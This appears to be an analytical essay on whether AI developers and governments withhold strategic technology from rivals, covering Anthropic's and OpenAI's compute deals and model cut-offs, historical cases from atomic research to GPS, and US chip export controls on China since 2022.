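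Falling prices suggest that Anthropic isn't trying to move chips from serving customers to research, since a developer that wanted to do that would be more likely to raise prices. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than its predecessor on typical workloads. Greater efficiency explains part of the fall. Competition probably explains some of the rest, since Zvi thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. A developer that reserves too many chips for research risks losing customers to competitors.

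### Compute deals between competitors

Anthropic's largest suppliers of cloud computing all have competing models.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $111 billion | Mostly only for serious breaches |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Mostly only for serious breaches |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Mostly only for serious breaches |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |

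The Google and Microsoft figures come from a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, and the Amazon figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) gives the cancellation terms and notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors and customers. They therefore share in its success, which makes foreclosure less attractive to them.

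Amazon's contract is strong evidence against a general move towards withholding. A company that expected AI to become decisive in a few years, and wanted its capacity back then, would be unwise to promise so much of it to a competitor until 2036. Still, a supplier can favour its own products without cancelling a contract. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors about cloud companies giving their own models better prices, placement or access to compute. Companies list risks in prospectuses partly to avoid lawsuits, so this warning isn't evidence that any supplier has done so.

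In February 2026, SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. That month Musk called Anthropic's model Claude "misanthropic and evil". In May SpaceX rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's payments were due to reach $1.25 billion a month under the original terms, and later amendments raised this to about $3.1 billion from December. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic.

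*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Musk's statement that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short notice period. That period lets SpaceX collect rent now and take the chips back if they become more valuable to it. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes training Grok 5 at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity. If SpaceX ended the contract in 2027, it might be hard to tell whether SpaceX wanted to weaken Anthropic or needed the chips.

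Losing this capacity would hurt Anthropic. Before the contract grew, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could leave before much of the replacement capacity is ready. But SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year unless it found another tenant. In November, Musk wrote that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

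Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. The plan resembles the excluded manufacturer's merger with the other supplier in Ordover, Saloner and Salop's model, and it gives cloud companies a reason to keep their terms attractive.

Developers owe so much for compute that it is hard for them to withhold their models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered all the compute. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions for Anthropic to recoup its spending. The company had about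 $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November, which together would cover roughly two years of payments on the five deals. A developer convinced that AI would be decisive within a year could therefore afford to withhold its models for a while, but it might go bankrupt if it was wrong.

### Refusals to supply models

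In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the AI coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was also short of compute. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access. A compute shortage is unlikely to have ended in those few weeks, so the competitive motive explains the timing better.

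OpenAI's motives in a similar dispute are less clear. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another coding tool. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and wouldn't provide any future models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said that more capable models such as GPT-6 Astra made it more accountable for how customers used them.

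IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the decision as a competitive move that strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. One piece of evidence for this is that developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. The cut-off would therefore have done little to stop them from misusing those models, but it would have made Cursor less convenient than Codex, which is a way of raising a rival's costs.

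But OpenAI extended the November deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. SpaceX accepted stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. OpenAI probably wasn't determined to shut out its rival, since it gave SpaceX its best model three months later. OpenAI could cancel the contract only for a limited time after the change of ownership, so it may have given notice mainly to get better terms. The companies haven't disclosed the financial terms, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

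Developers have been firmer with Chinese customers. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operated. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help Chinese competitors through distillation. National security seems to explain the ban better than competition alone, because the ban also covers businesses with no AI models of their own. However, a broad ban also makes it harder for a competitor to buy access through a subsidiary.

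The competitive motive is clearer in measures against distillation itself. Leading developers' terms forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing model, and these terms apply to American companies as well as Chinese ones. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking such terms, but said it would still let OpenAI use the model for benchmarking and safety tests.

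Safety explains the limited releases of powerful cyber tools better than competition does. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. The partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which a company trying to hold back its competitors would have left out. A shortage of compute may also have kept the release small, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software. In September OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, but it still competed for ordinary customers by selling a version that refused advanced cyber requests.

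Open-weight models limit what any of these refusals can achieve. A customer that loses access to Claude or GPT can download a Chinese model and run it on rented chips. American developers publish weights too, including OpenAI, which released two models in August 2025 that were weaker than its best. Such releases are consistent with developers withholding their best models, since publishing a weaker one can attract developers and push competitors to lower prices without giving up the lead.

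### Why Nvidia wants to sell to China

Nvidia earns its money from chips rather than from a leading AI model, so it benefits from having many AI developers as customers and has little reason to deny them chips. Selling to Chinese buyers would also reduce its dependence on a few large customers, some of which design their own chips and could later use those instead of Nvidia's. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

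Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that American controls help Huawei, because Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei will use the income to improve its products and compete abroad. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell the same production capacity to someone else, so a ban may cost it little this year. But it may cost Nvidia a lot later, once supply catches up and customers have got used to another company's software.

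A sale that is good for Nvidia can be bad for the United States. Suppose a sale earns $20 billion and raises China's chance of winning a conflict by 0.1 percentage points. If the prize in the conflict is worth $80 trillion, the expected damage to the United States is $80 billion. If Nvidia's shareholders would lose $5 trillion in an American defeat, their part of the expected damage is $5 billion. The shareholders therefore come out $15 billion ahead on average, while the country as a whole loses $60 billion. Nvidia should refuse the sale only if it raises China's chance by more than 0.4 percentage points, but the government should refuse it at anything above 0.025 percentage points.

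The US government can close this gap by denying a licence or charging Nvidia for the damage, but it has to estimate the damage itself, and companies have reason to push that estimate in their favour. Nvidia gains if officials believe chip sales keep China dependent, though Beijing's limits on H200 purchases have weakened that claim. Anthropic, which supports tighter controls, gains if officials believe those chips would help its Chinese competitors catch up.

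A company and its government can also disagree when the company refuses to sell. Cutting off Cursor might have helped OpenAI against SpaceX, but it would have done little for the United States against China, because OpenAI and SpaceX are both American. The US government has more reason to care whether American developers as a group stay ahead, and the group could slow down if one developer refuses to sell to another.

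## Earlier technologies withheld from allies and rivals

Long before AI, governments had to choose between selling a technology and withholding it. If rising stakes make withholding more attractive, governments should have become more restrictive as a technology's military value became clear. A few cases, from gunpowder to satellite navigation, allow a rough check. Atomic energy gets the most space because it came closest to being decisive, and because Britain and the United States each led at different times.

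### Britain's hesitation in 1941

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Earlier estimates were in tons. In the summer of 1941, the British government's MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb was feasible but very expensive. *Crucial?* (Lee 2022) reports that Britain was ahead of the United States in theory and experiment in late 1940, but that the Americans had far more industrial capacity.

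In 1940, when he badly needed American help, Churchill let a scientific mission take a large collection of British secrets to Washington, but he resisted going further on nuclear research. Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD committee, went to the United States in August 1941 and told American physicists about the committee's findings without official authority. In October, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill replied coolly two months later.

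Lee counts this among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with Washington. The American programme sped up after Pearl Harbor, and British scientists who visited in early 1942 found it had overtaken their own. When Churchill proposed in June that the two countries pool everything on equal terms, Britain had little left to offer. He believed Roosevelt had agreed, but American officials worked against the idea for the rest of the year. Margaret Gowing's official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945* (1964), records that John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned that Britain would fall behind unless it used its early work quickly.

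Churchill doesn't seem to have thought of the bomb as a decisive technology yet. He said in August 1941 that he was quite content with existing explosives. He was also disappointed by how little the Americans were doing for the British war effort, and his advisers saw less need than the scientists did for a close partnership. So the episode is weak evidence that high stakes cause withholding. It is better evidence that a country can lose bargaining power by withholding something the other side can soon work out for itself. Britain could have exchanged its secrets for a near-equal partnership in October 1941, but they were worth much less to the Americans eight months later.

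### The American restrictions of 1942–43

In late 1942 the American atomic bomb programme moved from research to production. On December 14, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser on the project, wrote to its civilian head, Vannevar Bush, proposing that the United States stop sharing most of its work with Britain. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) sets out Conant's reasoning. He thought allies should share military secrets only if doing so helped win the current war. Britain wasn't producing plutonium or enriched uranium, so telling it how to do so would not help. Restricting the information would also make it easier to keep secret. According to Wellerstein, Conant and Bush were also motivated by a suspicion, not mentioned in the letter, that the British wanted the technology for scientific and commercial prestige after the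 war.

Conant also considered retaliation. He thought it would be annoying but tolerable if Canada stopped supplying heavy water, which some reactors need. Losing Canadian uranium would be riskier until the Americans were sure of their own supply. A day later, Bush's committee told the government that it had enough ore under its control and was planning American heavy-water plants. In its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942, National Security Archive), the committee asked for clear instructions on what to share with Britain. Although the rival in this case was their closest ally, the Americans expected, in the terms of premise 5, that its response would do them little harm.

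The same report shows how quickly the stakes were rising. Two weeks earlier, physicists in Chicago had achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The committee now thought atomic power was feasible and could change economic relations throughout the world. It expected that any power plant would probably produce bomb material as a by-product, and it thought Germany could be six months to a year ahead. That fear should have counted in favour of sharing, since any delay to the American bomb made a German one more dangerous, and Conant could set it aside only because he believed British help was worth little.

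In January 1943 the Americans limited the exchange of atomic research to areas where British or Canadian work would benefit the American project. Churchill complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), a telegram to Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, that the War Department was asking for the results of British experiments while refusing to say anything about American ones. The State Department's *List of papers* shows that the British raised the matter again in late February, March and April, and that Hopkins twice promised an answer. Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* reports that Britain studied the possibility of a wholly independent programme but had little hope of finishing one during the war.

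The atomic bomb fits the argument best of all the cases. The United States and Britain exchanged information fairly freely while the bomb was a theory, and American officials restricted the exchange within weeks of learning that a chain reaction worked. But in the same months the American lead was growing, the British contribution was shrinking, and the army was taking over the project. Any of these could have led to tighter secrecy even if the stakes had stayed the same.

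### The Quebec Agreement and uranium

Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership at Quebec on August 19, 1943. According to Lee, Churchill accepted American command of the following year's Normandy landings as part of a bargain. The preamble in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) says the bomb might come sooner if Britain and America pooled their brains and resources. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it. Britain also gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

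The agreement promised "full and effective" exchange of scientific research, but left the design and operation of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that this was exactly the wording Groves needed to keep withholding information. The British learned a lot about plutonium from their work on the bomb itself, but the Americans let almost none of them into Hanford, where they produced it.

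Britain sent about 30 scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Lee finds that almost a third of the mission's long-term members led research groups there. One member, Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Conant had therefore been right about the danger to secrecy but wrong to think the British had nothing to offer. A supplier that lets in an ally gains the ally's talent but has to trust the ally's security checks.

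The two governments also tried to control the supply of uranium. In June 1944 they set up a joint trust to buy it, mainly from the Belgian Congo, and by the end of 1945 Groves believed that the trust controlled about 97% of the world's production. He thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. Soviet engineers used ore from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, much of it low-grade. The 97% figure covered only existing production, so it left out what a determined government could find if it was willing to pay more for worse ore.

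### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration on the atomic bomb project should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides decided to end it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). ("Tube Alloys" was the project's British code name.) In November 1945 President Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. Within months the American and British governments disagreed about what it meant.

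A State Department official, Arneson, gives the best account of the dispute in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Clement Attlee, now prime minister, argued that Britain had given up building its own plants during the war for the common good and was entitled to American help in building them. Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science, and that nobody had told him he was agreeing to hand over the design of a plutonium plant. American negotiators also worried that such a plant would be dangerously exposed in Britain if another war came. Attlee complained that Washington was eager to cooperate on uranium, where it gained most, but reluctant to share the information that would most benefit Britain.

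In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing "restricted data" with any foreign country. Brown notes that the penalties included death. Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement, which contained Roosevelt's promises to Britain, only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The legislators who cut Britain off therefore didn't know they were breaking an agreement, which is a problem for any theory in which a government weighs the gains from withholding against the losses.

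Brown writes that British officials started planning for plutonium production in September 1945, almost a year before the McMahon Act. Attlee told the American ambassador that Britain would build its own plants if the act became law, and ministers formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had already demanded one "whatever it costs" after an unpleasant conversation with his American counterpart. Gowing's *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) found that the decision came mostly from an almost instinctive belief that a great power had to have such a weapon. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* adds that every British government since then has wanted to keep the bomb. The act therefore probably didn't cause Britain to build one, though it removed the main alternative and made the work slower and more expensive.

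Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test. The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1949. American secrecy delayed Britain, an ally that had helped to invent the weapon, three years longer than it delayed the Soviet Union, the main enemy. Soviet spies account for part of the difference, and Stalin also gave his programme priority over almost everything else. A denial policy works best against countries that obey the rules and have other spending priorities, which are not usually its intended targets.

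Uranium gave Britain some leverage in the meantime. Under an arrangement from July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Arneson reports that the British built up far more than they could use while the American programme ran short. Under a deal in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and in return agreed to exchange information in nine areas. The deal also ended the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. The United States then shared less information than the British wanted.

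Congress loosened the law in 1954, but the larger change came in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed Washington. Congress then allowed the sharing of weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain qualified because it had built its own weapons despite the earlier restrictions. Lee argues that British leaders had built a bomb both to be independent and to give the United States a reason to negotiate with them again. Once Britain had the bomb, the Americans wanted as much control as possible over how Britain might use it.

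| Date | Who was ahead | Who wanted more sharing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | Britain, narrowly | United States | Britain delayed |
| January 1943 | United States | Britain | United States restricted exchange |
| August 1943 | United States | Britain | Partial exchange, in return for British concessions |
| August 1946 | United States | Britain | United States prohibited exchange by law |
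| January 1948 | United States | Britain, while the United States wanted uranium | Limited exchange |
| July 1958 | United States, but Britain had its own hydrogen bomb | Both | Broad exchange |

The Americans became more open with Britain three times even as the weapons grew more powerful, so military value alone cannot explain their decisions. Each time, either Britain had something they wanted or withholding no longer kept much from it. High stakes seem to have made the leading country want to refuse, but whether it did depended on what it would lose by refusing and how much refusal would still deny the other side.

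### Gunpowder ingredients and textile machines

A much older ban is consistent with the argument. In 1076 the court of China's Song dynasty banned exports of saltpetre and sulphur, two ingredients of gunpowder, to the neighbouring states of Liao and Western Xia. Alekseev and Lin, citing the historian Tonio Andrade, write that the court wanted to protect its military advantage. The Song army had published gunpowder recipes in 1044, so the ban came after gunpowder's military use was clear.

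The Song ban on gunpowder ingredients didn't protect the dynasty for long. The Jurchen founded the Jin state, overthrew the Liao and captured the Song capital in 1127, along with weapons and skilled workers. The Jin later used gunpowder bombs themselves. Restricting the ingredients could not help once an enemy had captured the people who knew how to use them. We know too little about eleventh-century trade to say whether the ban delayed anyone before then.

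During the eighteenth century, Britain's Parliament banned skilled workers from taking jobs abroad and then banned exports of a growing list of textile machines, mainly to protect British manufacturers from foreign competition. The technology spread anyway. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines, left for the United States in 1789 and built working copies in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, another emigrant, made textile machines in what is now Belgium, and his family's business became one of Europe's largest engineering firms.

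Britain's Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824, allowed some machinery exports under licence soon afterwards, and ended the export ban in 1843. Cotton manufacturers had wanted to keep the best machines from their foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell to them and argued that the ban only encouraged foreign machine makers. Nvidia and Anthropic have a similar disagreement about chip exports to China. The ban probably slowed the spread of British methods, since copying from memory was difficult, but it is weak evidence about strategically decisive technologies because hardly anyone thought cotton-spinning machines would decide a war.

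### Jet engines for the Soviet Union

In 1946 and 1947 Britain did nearly the opposite of what the argument predicts. Attlee's government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union 55 Nene and Derwent jet engines. The Nene was among the best jet engines in the world, and everyone involved knew that jets would replace propeller fighters. Relations with Moscow were already getting worse, and the Americans objected.

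Britain was desperate for foreign trade after the Second World War, and wanted Soviet timber and grain. Stafford Cripps, the minister responsible for trade, supported selling Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union. Officials thought the engines would soon be out of date, and that Soviet factories would struggle to copy their heat-resistant metals. The Soviet government promised not to use the engines for military purposes. Its engineers copied the Nene anyway, and an improved version powered the MiG-15, which shocked American pilots when it appeared over Korea in late 1950.

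Attlee's government seems to have made the sale in 1946 because it was poor and needed money immediately, and it gave little weight to a war that might come later. Its ministers made this decision while complaining that Washington wouldn't share atomic secrets with them. The sale could still fit the break-even rule if they underestimated the harm, but we can't test the rule if we explain every refusal by high stakes and every sale by a mistake about the stakes.

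The sale also shows why the number of items sold can be a poor measure of the harm. Fifty-five engines would have equipped a few squadrons at most, but as samples they helped Soviet factories build thousands. Quantity matters more for advanced AI chips, because a buyer without the machines to make them gets much less from a sample.

### CoCom and its disputes

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to limit what they sold to the Soviet bloc. It had no founding treaty, and its decisions needed unanimous agreement. Western European countries had traded more with the East than the United States had, so controls cost them more, and they argued about the lists of restricted goods from the start. Britain and others got the lists cut substantially in 1954. In 1957 Britain stopped applying stricter rules to China than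 to the Soviet Union.

Truman's officials had mixed motives even for these controls. According to Phenomenal World's review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), they also wanted the Export Control Act of 1949 to keep scarce goods at home and hold down prices. The bill nearly failed over a dispute about exports of cooking oils and fats.

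Controls tightened when American officials became more worried about military uses. In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, recommended paying less attention to how a buyer promised to use a product and more to the technology's military potential. The panel worried most about the transfer of manufacturing know-how. It thought a rival would learn less from taking a finished product apart, although the Soviet Union had copied the Nene jet engine after buying it from Britain.

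The United States loosened its controls on exports to China in the early 1980s, even as computers and chips were becoming more important to weapons. Carter and Reagan saw China as a partner against the Soviet Union, and in 1983 the Commerce Department moved it into the same export category as Western Europe and Japan. According to Phenomenal World, the value of approved export licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985. The technology's growing military value was not enough to make Washington withhold it from China, because Washington was focused on competing with the Soviet Union.

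The best-known violation came from inside the alliance. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the control systems. The first four machines sold for about $17 million. After the sale became public in 1987, American estimates put the cost of regaining the ability to track Soviet submarines in the billions of dollars. These estimates may have overstated the machines' effect, since Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. But even a tiny fraction of that cost would have exceeded the profit, and Toshiba Machine didn't have to pay any of it when it decided to sell.

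CoCom seems to have kept the Soviet Union several years behind in computing, though central planning was surely part of the cause. In the late 1960s, Soviet engineers decided to copy IBM's computers, which gave them working designs but committed them to following IBM's lead. The Soviet Union also ran a large industrial espionage programme. CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary and mainly calls for members to report sensitive sales to each other.

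### Encryption and satellite navigation

Encryption software had obvious military value, and the American government classified it as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export it only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million a second would try them all in 13 days. A 128-bit key, which American customers could buy, would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message encrypted with Netscape's export software, which took about eight days.

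Foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. A 1999 survey from George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. PGP, a strong encryption program written by the American programmer Phil Zimmermann, had spread worldwide over the internet soon after its release in 1991. The US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. Online commerce had made encryption much more valuable to civilians, and refusing to sell it no longer kept it from anyone competent, though its military value hadn't fallen. The weakened encryption once made for export remained in ordinary software for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could use it to weaken connections to many websites, including American ones.

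The Global Positioning System (GPS) is closer to renting out computing power, because the United States kept control of the satellites and could change the service at any time. From 1990 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres, and reserved the precise signal for its own and allied forces. During the Gulf War it had to switch the errors off because many American soldiers were using civilian receivers. Users also learned to correct the errors by measuring them with a receiver at a known location, and the US Coast Guard even broadcast such corrections.

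President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals in May 2000. The European Union still decided in 2002 to build its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could degrade or deny the signal again. Galileo began its first services in 2016. China completed global coverage with its own system, BeiDou, in 2020. It had started work on BeiDou in 1994, two years before the missile tests near Taiwan in which, according to a widely repeated story, it lost GPS signals and began to distrust the American system. Both also had commercial and industrial reasons to build their own systems. But ending the restriction didn't make foreign users feel safe, because the United States could reimpose it. A state that rents AI chips from abroad has the same worry about losing access.

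Gallagher and colleagues judge that denying others advanced navigation technology might still be feasible for a limited time, but that the security risk isn't clear enough to justify the loss to business. Some governments would also like to control computer vision, but they judge this infeasible because the technology has spread too widely and too much of it is software.

### Comparing the cases

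| Case | Who withheld, and from whom | More restrictive as military value became clear? | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder ingredients, 1076 | Song China, from Liao and Western Xia | Probably | Unknown at first, failed later | The Jin captured weapons and workers |
| Textile machinery, until 1843 | Britain, from all foreigners | No, the aim was commercial | Some delay, many leaks | Recruited workers, copied machines |
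| Atomic research, 1941 | Britain, from the United States | No, Churchill doubted the need | Failed within months | Built a larger programme |
| Atomic weapons, 1942–58 | United States, from Britain | Yes, with interruptions | Years of delay | Built a bomb, then regained access |
| Jet engines, 1946–47 | Nobody: Britain sold them to the Soviet Union | No | None | Copied the Nene for the MiG-15 |
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Western allies, from communist states | Yes towards the Soviet Union, no towards China in the 1980s | Delay, with serious leaks | Spied, copied and bought illegally |
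| Encryption, 1990s | United States, from foreign customers | No, controls loosened | Little against capable users | Used foreign or free software |
| GPS, 1990–2000 | United States, from civilians worldwide | No, controls loosened | Partial, then easy to correct | Built Galileo and BeiDou |

Only three of these eight cases clearly or probably fit the argument, and one of the three reversed itself when it came to China. In all three, the supplier worried about a particular military or political competitor and lost fairly little civilian trade through the restrictions. Encryption and GPS became valuable to so many civilians that refusing them cost more each year. The export-tax formula from *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* allows for both patterns. AI is becoming more valuable to both armies and civilians, so we can't tell from history which way policy will go.

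Withholding a technology usually delayed other states but almost never stopped a large state that badly wanted it. The delay ranged from months in 1941 to about six years between the McMahon Act and the British bomb. Whether six years would be enough for AI depends on how soon AI becomes decisive.

### Remembered refusals and forgotten sales

These cases aren't a fair sample, because historians write about denials that led to a bomb or a scandal and rarely about routine licence approvals. People remember the 1941 oil embargo, for example, because war followed.

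Suppose governments made 200 decisions about very important technologies and 200 about less important ones, and refused 30% of each. Importance would then have no effect on refusal. But if historians recorded all 60 refusals of important technologies and only ten of the others, a reader would find 60 cases that seem to support the argument and ten that don't. Counting sales as well would avoid this bias. Britain's sale of Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union is famous only because it went badly, and there must be many lesser-known sales. In the 1930s, for instance, American engineers helped design Soviet tractor factories that later produced tanks.

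Alekseev and Lin partly avoid this bias because they study trade across thousands of goods, including those that nobody restricted. They find that goods with both military and civilian uses were traded within the Cold War blocs as if each bloc subsidised that trade, by the equivalent of 40% at the peak in 1990. The effect then shrank for decades, until the war in Ukraine reversed about half of the decline. They also find that new export restrictions shifted towards military goods as security worsened. Together, these findings support the argument better than a list of famous bans does, but they concern a general sense of danger rather than one technology becoming decisive.

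Selection bias also affects the evidence that denial fails. Gallagher and colleagues found that denial rarely stopped "determined" states from getting what they wanted, but we mostly call a state determined if it kept going. States that decided the effort wasn't worth it and gave up are denial's clearest successes, but they leave little for historians to study. Denial's true record is probably somewhat better than the famous cases suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

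### Where the analogies fail

AI chips are mass-market goods, so refusing to sell them costs companies billions of dollars and leaves many civilian users looking for another supplier. No company lost civilian customers when the United States stopped sharing plutonium designs with Britain. Encryption and GPS are closer precedents for this commercial pressure, but capable foreigners could match American encryption almost immediately, while Chinese factories still can't match the best American-designed chips. Chip controls may therefore be harder to maintain than the strict controls on atomic energy were, and harder to get around than the controls on encryption.

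The technologies also differ in what a buyer or thief gets from a single copy. Slater needed a workshop to build his spinning machines, and Soviet engineers needed special metals to copy the Nene. Fuchs's information saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to produce the plutonium. A stolen AI model already works for anyone with enough chips to run it. Having one chip, however, does little to help a rival make more, so past cases suggest that denying a rival chips is more likely to work than denying it models. Denying it chips also limits how widely it can use a model it has stolen.

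Private companies hold most AI technology, whereas the American government owned the plants that made its nuclear bombs, decided who worked there and could threaten workers with execution. Gallagher and colleagues list private leadership among the reasons new technologies are harder to control, along with the growing importance of software, uses well beyond weapons of mass destruction, and close economic ties between rivals. Britain's machine makers and Rolls-Royce were private too, and the government eventually let them sell abroad. But unlike AI companies, neither had researchers who knew more than the government about what the technology would be able to do a year later.

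The bomb was also a threshold, because once Britain had one in 1952 it could destroy a city, even though American bombs were better. By contrast, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a leading AI model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so if a country needs three years to match today's best model, the best model by then will cost 8 to 43 times as much. Denial should therefore work for longer than it did with atomic weapons. Rising costs help less if the supplier fears one particular capability, because a weaker model may be enough. In British and American tests, Moonshot's open Kimi K3 model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, but a user who needs only one success can keep trying.

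Alongside secrecy, the United States and other suppliers began in the 1950s to offer many countries civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections and a promise not to build weapons. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that these cooperative arrangements, though weaker than some governments wanted, were more stable and successful than denial was for conventional military technology. They think the same approach would be the most feasible for AI if governments could agree on rules for its use. Inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel rods, but telling what a chip is computing is far harder.

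## US chip controls on China since 2022 and their leaks through other countries

The United States has changed its rules on selling AI chips to China several times since October 2022, while AI has kept improving. If suppliers restrict access more as AI nears strategic decisiveness, the rules should have kept getting stricter. They did until January 2025. Over the following year, the Trump administration dropped one major rule, banned and then allowed one chip, and approved sales of a much better one. It didn't tighten the controls broadly again until November 2026.

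### Four rounds of tightening

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT came out. According to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they covered advanced chips, computers containing those chips, and certain items for making chips. An exporter needed a licence to send China a chip with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training large models, needed a licence because it did 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and had a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

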